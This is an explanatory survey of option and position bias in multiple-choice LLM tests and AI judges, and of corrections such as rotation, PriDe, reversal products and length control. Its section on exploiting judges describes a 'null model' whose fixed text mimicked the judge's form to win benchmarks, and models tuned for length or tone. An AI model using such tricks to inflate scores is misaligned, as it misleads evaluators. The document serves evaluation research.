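Cao and colleagues removed every question that their models could often answer from the options alone. Scores fell on almost every benchmark, by an average of 22.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because a knowledgeable model can sometimes infer the question from the options, so the method also discards questions that the model would have answered correctly without the shortcut. On MMLU, the top three models, Qwen2-72B, LLaMA-3-70B and Yi-1.5-34B, stayed in the same order. On HellaSwag, the much smaller InternLM-2.5-7B trailed Qwen2-72B by 1.5 points on the full benchmark but led it by 3 on the remaining questions.

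## How is option bias corrected in multiple-choice tests, and what does each correction change?

Some corrections for option bias leave the model's answers alone and change only how the test is arranged or marked. Others replace the model's answer with a corrected one. Two corrections that remove a similar amount of bias can raise accuracy by quite different amounts, so none of them gives a single true score.

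### Shuffling and rotating the options

The method that takes the least compute is to shuffle each question's options at random and ask the question once. This spreads the right answers only roughly evenly across the positions, so the score still depends partly on chance. The earlier example model, with 30 flipping questions in 100, has an expected score of 65%, but the random choice of orders alone gives its score a standard deviation of up to 2.7 points. With 10,000 similar questions, that shrinks to about 0.3 points.

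Asking each question with its options in several orders removes this luck. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so evaluators usually rotate the options instead of trying every order, going from A B C D to B C D A, and so on. These orderings are balanced because each option appears once in every position, and a question with four options needs only four requests. The evaluator then averages the marks.

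Rotations miss some answer flips. Ok and colleagues tested a group of open models on all 24 orders of four options. On average, answers flipped on 37.7% of questions within the four rotations and on 47.2% within the full set. Of the questions stable under rotation, about one in ten flipped in another balanced set of four orders. The four rotations still ranked the models almost exactly as the full set did, so they are good enough for comparing models but can't prove that an answer is stable.

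### Requiring the right answer in every rotation

*MMBench* (2023) introduced a stricter rule, CircularEval, for questions about images. The evaluator rotates the options in the same way, but gives credit for a question only if the model answers correctly in every rotation. The evaluator can stop at the first mistake, so it usually makes fewer requests than there are options.

Under CircularEval, random guessing on four options scores 0.4% instead of 25%. GPT-4v's score fell by 10.8 points to 74.3%, and OpenFlamingo v2's fell from 36.7% to 2.6%. Almost all of OpenFlamingo v2's right answers had therefore depended on option order or luck. CircularEval also widened some gaps between models. The larger LLaVA-v1.5 model led the smaller one by 2.1 points in a single pass and by 4.7 points under CircularEval.

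The rule becomes stricter as the number of options grows. Suppose a model with no option bias answers a question correctly nine times in ten, whatever the order. It passes all four rotations 66% of the time but all seven only 48% of the time, so the rule penalises ordinary randomness as well as bias. *MangaUB* (2024), a test of manga comprehension with up to seven options, adds a second score for questions with more than four. This score counts a question as correct if the right answer is the model's single most frequent answer across the rotations.

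Benchmarks still use the strict rule. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish test of image understanding, applies it to multiple-choice questions but asks yes/no questions only once. Random guessing would score 50% on the yes/no questions and under 4% on questions with three options, so scores on the two types are not directly comparable.

The extra requests may add little when the goal is to rank models. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports broadly the same rankings from a single pass and from the strict rule. It also reports results from counting each rotation as a separate question, which occasionally raised scores above those from a single pass. Questions with more options have more rotations, so they gained extra weight, and some of them were easier. Averaging the marks within each question first would avoid this.

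### Dividing out a preference for a letter

Telling a model to avoid bias does not work well. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and asked it to consider them without bias, its spread in accuracy across the option letters on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. Prior correction instead adjusts the model's probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues developed its predecessor, contextual calibration, for GPT-3 in 2021. They kept the instructions and the solved examples in the prompt but replaced the text to be classified with something meaningless, such as "N/A". With one negative and one positive film review as examples, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive, although it should have been 50%. To correct this bias, they divided each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the meaningless one. If the model rates a review as 58% positive and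 42% negative, dividing gives 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so the review now counts as negative.

The correction takes only a few extra requests per prompt, and it raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 points. But a meaningless text is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes" because they match, rather than because of its usual preferences, so dividing by that result adds a new bias.

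PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by estimating the preference from real questions. It assumes that the probability of a letter is the product of two parts, a fixed preference for the letter and the model's belief in the option behind it:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(option at i).

The evaluator asks some of the questions in all n rotations. Each option appears once behind every letter, so the beliefs contribute equally to every letter's average log probability. What differs between the letters is the preference:

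prior(i) ∝ exp( (1/n) × Σ log P(letter i) ),

where the sum runs over the rotations. The evaluator averages this estimate over the sampled questions and uses it to correct the remaining ones, each asked in one order only:

corrected belief(option at i) ∝ P(letter i) / prior(i).

Suppose that on a two-option question, a model's belief is 55% for option X and 45% for option Y, and its preference is 60% for the letter A and 40% for B. The model gives A a probability of 64.7% when X is at A, and 55.1% when Y is at A, so it picks A both times and its answer changes from X to Y. The geometric means over the two orders are 0.597 for A and 0.398 for B, which rescale to the true preference of 60% and 40%. Dividing each letter's probability by this preference and rescaling gives X 55% in both orders, so the model picks X both times.

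Zheng and colleagues found that 5% of the questions were enough for a stable estimate. With four options, this takes an average of 1.15 requests per question, compared with 4 for full rotation. An estimate from one subject also worked reasonably well in others, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers that the model had little confidence in, and the new answer was usually among the model's original top two.

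### Multiplying probabilities over two orders

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, proposed a method that needs two requests per question, one with the options in their original order and one with the order reversed. The evaluator multiplies the two probabilities that each option receives and picks the option with the largest product:

score(option) = P(its letter, original order) × P(its letter, reversed order).

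For GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on six benchmarks by 2.3 to 4.6 points over the average of the two single orders.

Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so the product removes some letter preferences but not others. Suppose a model's preferences for A, B, C and D are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. An option that moves between A and D gains a factor of 8 × 1 = 8, and one that moves between B and C gains 4 × 2 = 8, so the preference cancels exactly. If the model favours only A, with a ratio of 2 : 1 : 1 : 1, the outer options gain a factor of 2 and the inner ones a factor of 1, so the outer options keep an unfair advantage.

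Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial preferences to the stored probabilities of open models. A preference that fell steadily from A to D did not change any of the method's answers, but the method did not remove a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. The models' own preferences were a mixture of the two kinds, and about half of their strength remained after the reversal.

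### Placing right answers in unpopular positions

The method in *SCOPE* first measures which positions a model prefers when it has nothing to go on. It sends the model 1,000 null prompts, which ask it to choose between meaningless options. The evaluator then puts the right answers most often where the model chose least often. If p(i) is the share of null prompts in which the model chose position i, the right answer goes to position i with probability

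q(i) = (1 / p(i)) / Σ (1 / p(j)).

Suppose a model chooses the four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The right answers then go to these positions with probabilities of 12%, 16%, 24% and 48%. A model that guessed only by position would score

0.40 × 0.12 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.48 = 19.2%.

The method in *SCOPE* gives biased models a lower chance score than the 25% an unbiased model would get by guessing, although the paper describes it as equalising the chance of a lucky guess. Placing the right answers equally often in each position would give every model a chance score of exactly 25%, whatever its preferences.

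Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chance score was 0.4%, so by the formula above, more than 90% of the right answers must have been in positions that the model had chosen in fewer than 4% of the null prompts. That is about as uneven as putting nearly every right answer at a favoured letter, but it puts the model at a disadvantage. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the right answers were only in positions it seldom chose.

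The method also moves the wrong option most similar to the right answer away from it, because models may confuse neighbouring options. In a separate test, Claude 3 Haiku picked the similar option less often when the two were kept apart (33.4%, down from 42.2%), but its accuracy hardly changed. Both steps require the answer key, so the method can only be used in a test. Each model also gets its own version of the questions.

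### Removing the letters

If all the options have the same label, a preference for a letter can't affect the answer, but the model needs another way to state its choice. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, open models usually lost accuracy without letters because the evaluation compared the probabilities of whole option texts. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote out its choice instead, and its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 67.2% to 66.7%.

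Nowak and colleagues built a marking method called matched-and-dashed, which puts a dash before every option and prompts the model to write out the full text of its choice. A program extracts the final answer, and a small embedding model compares it with each option. The most similar option counts as the model's choice, so a synonym or a small change in wording doesn't affect the mark. The method needs one request per question and adds about 3% to the computing time.

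Across 13 open models and five benchmarks, the variance in accuracy between positions of the right answer fell to about a third of its original value, while average accuracy fell only slightly. In four of the five benchmarks, Nowak and colleagues also moved the right answers in the solved examples to the same position as in the test questions. The improvement therefore reflects both less influence from the examples and less option bias.

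The options still appear in a fixed order, so position bias can remain. On the random-word questions of NonsenseQA, some models still scored about 50% with this method when the examples shared a position. Similarity matching could also fail when options differ by a single character, as in the latch question, where "S=0, R=1" and "S=1, R=0" contain the same symbols.

*SCOPE* reports a far worse result for unlabelled options. Claude 3 Haiku scored 67.6% on MMLU in the standard format, 67.1% without labels and 64.6% with shuffled options, but only 23.8% with both changes. *SCOPE* attributes this drop to the model's reliance on shortcuts. A marking error seems more likely, since neither change alone lowered the score much and Nowak and colleagues' models handled both at once.

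### Two models with the same bias score

Many studies measure option bias with one number, such as how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the option letters. Ok and colleagues show that this number combines two behaviours.

Ask every question once in each rotation of its K options, and let f(r) be the share of all answers that fall on letter r. Without option bias, every share is 1/K. The spread of letter choices is the standard deviation

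SD(f) = √( (1/K) × Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² ).

If a model chooses the same content in every rotation, that content appears once behind each letter, so the question adds one answer to every letter. Stable questions therefore cannot make the shares uneven. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. Then

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

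f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

Each deviation from an even share is F times the deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviations have the same ratio:

SD(f) = F × SD(g).

The last term, SD(g), is the positional skew, so the spread of letter choices is exactly the flip rate times this skew. This holds for any balanced orderings, and an evaluator can calculate both factors without knowing the right answers.

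The table shows two models that answer 100 questions in four rotations each.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping questions | 20 | 40 |
| Shares of their answers on A, B, C, D | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| All 400 answers on A, B, C, D | 124, 92, 92, 92 | 124, 92, 92, 92 |

Model Y changes its answer on twice as many questions, but the totals for each letter are identical. A correction that removed only the preference for A would bring both scores to zero but could still leave model Y changing its answer on 40 questions.

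### What prior correction and the reversal product change

Ok and colleagues measured both factors in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They took the most probable letter as the answer.

The flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, compared with −0.33 for positional skew. The first correlation is partly arithmetic, because every question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. A model with 90% accuracy on four options can therefore flip on at most 40% of questions. But the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option results with accuracy too low for this limit to matter.

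Flips were also more common when the models were less certain. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping question has the smaller probability gap between the top two letters about 85% of the time. The skew instead followed the models' letter preferences, as estimated with PriDe on separate questions.

The next table compares the corrections on benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric averages. The accuracy range is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the right answer, and a rank reversal is a pair of models whose order changes with the rotation.

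| Correction | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy range (points) | Rank reversals (% of pairs) | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4 | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6 | +2.8 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6 | +2.9 |

PriDe mainly reduces the skew, while the reversal product mainly reduces flips. PriDe left the flip rate essentially unchanged because nearly as many questions started flipping as stopped. If every question had the same letter preference, as in the worked example, PriDe would remove the flips too. A single average evidently fits many questions badly, though Ok and colleagues did not establish why.

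PriDe also left the number of rank reversals unchanged. An evaluator who plans to test models in only one order would therefore gain more from the reversal product, although it takes nearly twice as much computation as PriDe.

More stable answers are not always right. Under the reversal product, answers stopped flipping on about 16% of all questions, but on roughly two in five of these, the models settled on a wrong option. The share of questions on which models chose the same wrong option in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy. In nine out of ten such cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy together with the flip rate and the skew.

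### Does a correction reveal true ability?

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy range by similar amounts, but PriDe raises accuracy by 0.5 points and the reversal product by 2.8. If both measured a model's true ability, their scores should be similar. The reversal product combines two attempts at each question, which can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to option bias.

Majority voting can change a model's score even if the model has no option bias. Suppose such a model is uncertain between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently and the evaluator takes the majority answer, it is right 68% of the time. On a question where it picks the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers this to 32%. Voting therefore raises the total score if the model favours the right answer on enough of its uncertain questions.

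A well-known early example is Medprompt, a prompting method for GPT-4 described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). It shuffled the options of each medical question five times, had GPT-4 reason through each version, and took the most frequent answer. This step added 2.2 points on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The paper notes that shuffling also makes the reasoning more varied, which improves the vote. Medprompt added shuffling and voting in one step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting a bias.

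Zheng and colleagues compare averaging over rotations to a panel of experts who each see the options in a different order. Averaging changed even some of the model's confident answers, while PriDe seldom changed those.

Results in *SCOPE* also separate stability from accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 500 everyday-reasoning questions five times each under several methods.

| Method | Right all five times | Same wrong answer all five times | Right at least three times |
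|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 337 | 34 | 419 |
| Right answers in unpopular positions | 398 | 59 | 417 |
| Majority vote over ten shuffles | 389 | 33 | 435 |

Placing the correct answers in positions the model rarely chooses made its responses more repeatable but did not increase the number of questions it usually got right. Voting increased that number without adding consistent mistakes. The placement used in *SCOPE* deliberately handicaps the model by an amount that depends on the model's bias, although *SCOPE* presents its method as the one that reveals real understanding.

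The average over balanced orderings is easier to interpret because it is the score to expect when someone lists the options in an arbitrary order and asks once. A score based on voting or on the reversal product measures the model combined with a procedure, so it is a fair measure of performance only if users will also run that procedure.

### When only text is available

Many commercial models return text without letter probabilities. The table shows which methods still work, with costs for questions with four options.

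| Method | Requests per question | Works from text alone? | Uses the answer key to place or choose answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 1 | Yes | No |
| All rotations, marks averaged | 4 | Yes | No |
| Right in every rotation | Up to 4 | Yes | No |
| Majority vote over five shuffles | 5 | Yes | No |
| Contextual calibration | 1, plus a few per prompt | No | No |
| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 | Only with repeated sampling | No |
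| Reversal product | 2 | Only with repeated sampling | No |
| Answers in unpopular positions | 1, plus 1,000 per model | Yes | Yes |
| Matched-and-dashed | 1 | Yes | No |

If a model doesn't provide answer probabilities, an evaluator can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model chooses each answer letter. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-turbo by sampling 100 answers, but this repeated sampling removes most of PriDe's efficiency advantage.

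Wei and colleagues devised a method for text that takes less computation. The evaluator first uses about 200 separate questions to find the letter that the model chooses most often. If the model chooses any other letter in the test, that counts as its answer. If it chooses that letter, the evaluator uses its answer to the same question with the options in reverse order. When the reversal changed which letter stood in front of each option, the method raised the accuracy of six models on MMLU by 0.6 to 2.6 points. On Winogrande, a test with only two options per question, all six models lost accuracy, by up to 5.8 points.

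Wei and colleagues could not explain the losses. One weakness of the rule is that, with two options, whenever the model's answer flips on reordering, it picks the option that originally had the less popular letter, whether or not that option is right. The rule therefore cannot be expected to improve accuracy on a test with evenly placed answers, but this does not explain a loss of several points.

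Some recent commercial models may have little option bias left to correct. Ok and colleagues asked three GPT models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotations, then repeated the first order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the prompt stayed the same and on 1.6% when the order changed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often after reordering, on 21.0% of questions compared with 16.8% when the prompt stayed the same. None of the three showed a detectable skew towards particular letters.

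## How are the biases of AI judges exploited, and how are they removed?

An AI judge that compares two answers is in effect answering a multiple-choice question with two options. A benchmark repeats this comparison for many questions, often with the same reference model as the opponent, and reports the share that a model wins. Developers use these win rates as a quick substitute for human votes, which can take weeks to collect.

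The competing models write the answers the judge compares, so a developer can influence more than their order. It can train its model to write longer answers, add headings or sound friendlier. If the judge rewards these features, the model's win rate rises even when the content is no better.

### Two early demonstrations

In 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that changing the order of two answers could reverse an AI judge's verdict. They had ChatGPT compare its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. Vicuna won on 66 questions when its answers came second, but on only two when they came first. GPT-4 was a more consistent judge, but its verdict still changed with the order on 37 of the same 80 questions. When the opponent was the much weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4's verdict changed on only four, so order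 mattered more when the answers were close in quality.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the user asks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions with GPT-4 as the judge, it reached a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. Null models also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks with AI judges.

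Fixed answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text instead imitated the layout of the judge's form, so the judge failed to identify which parts were the answers it had to compare. Zheng and colleagues also designed the text to win from either position, so swapping the answers would not have stopped it. A benchmark needs other defences against answers that interfere with the judging prompt. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how easily the same text would fool a current judge.

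### Judging every pair in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time. A small model from *BayesJudge* explains why one order isn't enough. Let θ be the strength of the judge's preference for the content of answer X over answer Y, and β its preference for whatever comes first. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks X are

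X first: 2θ + 2β

X second: 2θ − 2β.

An evaluator who tries only the first order sees the sum of θ and β, and cannot tell whether the judge prefers the answer or its position. With both orders, adding the two lines cancels β and subtracting them cancels θ. Suppose a judge picks X 95% of the time when X comes first and 27% when it comes second. The log-odds are about 3 and −1, so 2θ is 1 and 2β is 2. Without the position bias, this judge would pick X about 73% of the time.

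Most evaluators use a simpler method, giving an answer one point if it wins in both orders, half a point if it wins in one, and none if it loses in both. If the judge returns probabilities, they can average those across the two orders instead. Either way, a general preference for one position no longer favours either model.

Averaging over both orders makes the comparison fair, but it may not make the judge much more accurate. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested it on eight typed decision models. These return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass, without writing any text, which makes them much cheaper than ordinary AI judges. Averaging doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance.

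Telling the judge to ignore the order does not reliably remove position bias, as is also true in multiple-choice tests. All the prompts in this study included such an instruction, and all eight typed decision models still showed the bias.

### Correcting for length

Swapping cannot remove a preference for long answers, because an answer keeps its length wherever it stands. The creators of AlpacaEval dealt with this by statistical means. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, published in 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things. For a model m, a baseline model b and an instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers m is

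P(m wins on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The first term is the difference in general quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how much the verdict depends on the difference in length. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous answer has little more effect than a very long one. The third term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

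After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. Suppose two models are equally good, but m's answers are always one standard deviation longer and φ_m is 0.8. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, which gives m a raw win rate of about 65%, and setting the term to zero brings the rate back to 50%.

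Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be more concise or more verbose. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression assumes that the effect of length can be separated from the effect of quality. If a model writes longer answers because it includes more useful detail, the correction removes some of the credit the model deserves. The correction can also give too much credit, as it did with the null model. Because that model's text was short, the regression added the votes it would supposedly have won at normal length, which raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

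### Style control and the Llama 4 episode

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. Its judges are human, but they also react to presentation, and in August 2024 the site introduced a similar correction called style control. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k × d_k ),

where the β terms are the models' strengths (unrelated to the position bias β above). Each d_k is a standardised difference in one feature of the answers, and γ_k is the weight of that feature. The features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The site ranks the models by the β terms alone.

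Length mattered far more than any formatting feature, with a weight of 0.249 compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed both the value and the limits of style control. The announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick and attributed it to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The experimental version ranked second overall and fifth under style control.

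After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. It said that style and tone had been an important factor, and that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised and optimised for human preference. It also changed its rules for submissions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to implementations that still needed to be stabilised. The released version of Maverick later entered the ranking in about 32nd place.

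Style control moved the experimental model down only three places, far less than the gap between the two versions. It counts features such as headings and words, which does not capture a chatty or enthusiastic tone. The two versions may also have differed in ways that users reasonably preferred, so style may not explain the whole gap. The clearer problem was that the published score belonged to a different model.

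### How much order matters to the judges of 2026

Judges also change some verdicts when nothing in the prompt has changed. To subtract these, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice. Their measure, the excess, is

excess = share of verdicts changed by the swap − share changed by a plain repetition.

The excess can understate the effect of order, because a random change sometimes undoes a change caused by the swap. If the swap alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts and chance alone would change 10, about 26 verdicts will differ after the swap, so the excess is 16 rather than 20. The understatement is negligible for judges that nearly always give the same verdict when asked again.

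They applied this to 439 pairs of answers, using seven ordinary AI judges that write a short explanation before the verdict and eight typed decision models. The table shows all the ordinary judges and four of the typed models. The last column shows how much an answer's share of verdicts changed when it moved to second place, first for the better answer of each pair and then for the worse one.

| Judge | Changed by swap (%) | Changed by repetition (%) | Excess (per 100) | Shift towards second place (points) |
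|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 4 | 37 | −42, −36 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26 | 5 | 21 | −22, −23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0, −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0, +1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2, 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 9 | 6 | −6, −8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 | 9 | 6 | −2, +1 |
| Jev 1.13 (typed) | 10 | 2 | 8 | +5, +6 |
| Perplexity Decider (typed) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0, 0 |
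| Clef (typed) | 14 | 0 | 14 | +7, +9 |
| Tev1 4B (typed) | 24 | 0 | 24 | +19, +17 |

The two older judges strongly favoured the first answer. Among the five ordinary judges of 2026, the excess is at most 6, and the three larger commercial models are close to zero. The results for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 are less clear because their confidence intervals reach 10 and 9.

Most typed decision models are sensitive to order, as older judges were, although less strongly than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cause of this sensitivity is unknown, but it could be the models' additional training, the form of the request or the lack of an explanation. The lack of an explanation would fit the multiple-choice results, where models that answered directly usually showed more position bias than models that reasoned first.

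Clef is built on Qwen3.8-27B. Swapping the order changes about 14% of Clef's verdicts and 15% of Qwen's, but many of Qwen's changes are random, so its excess is 6, compared with 14 for Clef. Clef is therefore more biased, although a single verdict from either model is about equally likely to change when the order is swapped.

Low confidence in a judge's verdict is a useful warning sign of position bias. In an earlier test of Jev that Lukassen and colleagues cite, reversing the order of the answers changed 46% of the verdicts it gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 verdicts with a probability of at least 0.9. An evaluator could save money by checking only the uncertain verdicts in both orders.

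### Judges that are reliable and biased

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their measure of position bias is the net lean,

lean = | share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5 |,

taken over both orders of every pair. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same family could differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. The study switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of thinking models, so these figures do not describe the same models when they reason at length.

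Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two most repeatable judges in the study. When given the same pairs in the same order again, they scored 0.992 and 0.988 for agreement with their earlier choices, where 1 is perfect. But a judge that always picks the first answer would also score 1, so repeating a test can't reveal position bias unless the evaluator changes the order.

The exact sizes of these leans are doubtful. As with uneven letter choices in multiple-choice tests, only pairs whose verdicts change can create a lean. When every verdict names a winner, the lean can be at most half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs, so its lean can be at most 0.095, which is half the reported value.

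Ties may explain part of this discrepancy. A judge that declares a tie in 10% of cases and splits the rest evenly picks the first answer 45% of the time, so the formula would give it a lean of 0.05 even though it has no preference. The main finding about Qwen 3 8B does not depend on the lean. The model almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt, so the order of the answers must cause almost all of its 18.9% of changes.

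### Why the studies disagree

*BayesJudge* reports a much stronger position bias in one recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared pairs of summaries of the same news article in both orders. Its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. The rest mostly involved less regular changes. The estimated β is −2.35, which means that for two equally good summaries, the odds are about 110 to 1 in favour of the second, ignoring ties. The corresponding odds were about 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

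Yet Norman and colleagues found that the same Claude model changed its verdict on only 12.3% of pairs in MT-Bench, with a lean of 0.041. Since the model is the same, the difference probably comes from the task. Summaries of one article are often similar in quality, whereas MT-Bench compares answers from chatbots of very different strength. In *BayesJudge*, the judge also had to reply with a single letter, without first explaining its choice. No study has varied these two conditions separately for this model, so it is unclear which matters more.

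Difficulty had a similar effect within Norman and colleagues' own study. The median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a set of harder comparisons with objectively correct answers. But the rate fell for two of the strongest judges, from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.5% to 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, perhaps because they could usually work out which answer was right.

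Part of the disagreement comes from how position bias is measured. A judge can change many verdicts when the answers are swapped yet have no net lean towards either place, just as a multiple-choice model can have a high flip rate without much skew. Perplexity Decider repeated all its verdicts on identical prompts but changed 8% after a swap. As many of these changes favoured the first place as the second, so a test of its lean alone would have found no position bias.

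In Norman and colleagues' study, MiniMax M2.7 had a lean of only 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18.1% of pairs, almost as many as Qwen 3 8B. It was also the least repeatable judge, so many of its changes were probably random. Random changes largely average out in a ranking based on hundreds of comparisons, but they matter more when a single verdict has consequences, such as deciding whether an answer enters a training set.

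The scales also differ. On Norman and colleagues' scale, a lean of 0.10 means that the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time, so an answer's win rate is 20 percentage points higher in first place than in second. GPT-4o's shift of about 22 points in the table above would be a lean of about 0.11. Norman and colleagues measured 0.045, and different questions or a different version of the model could explain the remaining difference.

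### Length, tone and citations in newer judges

Newer judges no longer seem to reward length itself. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. But this correlation cannot separate length from content, and good answers are often longer, so a correlation near zero could also mean that judges penalize padding.

Lukassen and colleagues ran a more informative experiment that changed only the length. They took pairs of correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded the clearer one with redundant sentences. The padding raised the share of cases in which GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the clearer answer from 86% to 95%. For the median judge of 2026, the share fell from 97% to 85%. The prompt told the judges to disregard length, so this is a bias in the strict sense, although many readers would also prefer the shorter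 version.

Tone had the largest effect. When a rewrite made the clearer answer sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the median judge of 2026 preferred it in 30% of cases, down from 97%. Rewriting the worse answer in the same way had almost no effect on the judges' preferences. The effect also varied by rewrite, from changing nearly every judge's preference to changing hardly any. The rewrites may also have made the answer less clear, in which case the judges were partly right to mark it down.

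It is easier to exploit a judge that rewards a feature than one that penalizes it. A developer controls only its own model's answers, so it can gain by adding headings or length that the judge rewards. If the judge penalizes padding and emotional language, the developer does best to leave them out, which many users would welcome anyway.

Claims of popularity are easier to exploit, at least with typed decision models. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. This changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance in the ordinary judges of 2026, compared with 26 in Perplexity Decider and 27 in Clef. Evaluators can prevent this by removing vote counts, ratings and model names before judging.

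### When the layout of a test hides the bias

Testing a judge requires pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and the position of that answer affects the result. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CALM, a widely used test that covers twelve biases, including position, length, tone, fake citations and claimed majorities. For most of them, CALM presents a pair of answers, changes one irrelevant feature and checks whether the judge's verdict stays the same.

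When Lukassen and colleagues reused the data that Ye and colleagues released, they found that the better answer always came first. A judge that favours the first answer therefore looks more accurate on this data than it is. This ordering can also hide other biases. If a fake citation makes the second answer more attractive, a judge with a strong preference for the first answer may not change its verdict, so it looks resistant to fake citations. Lukassen and colleagues avoided both problems by putting the better answer first in half of the pairs.

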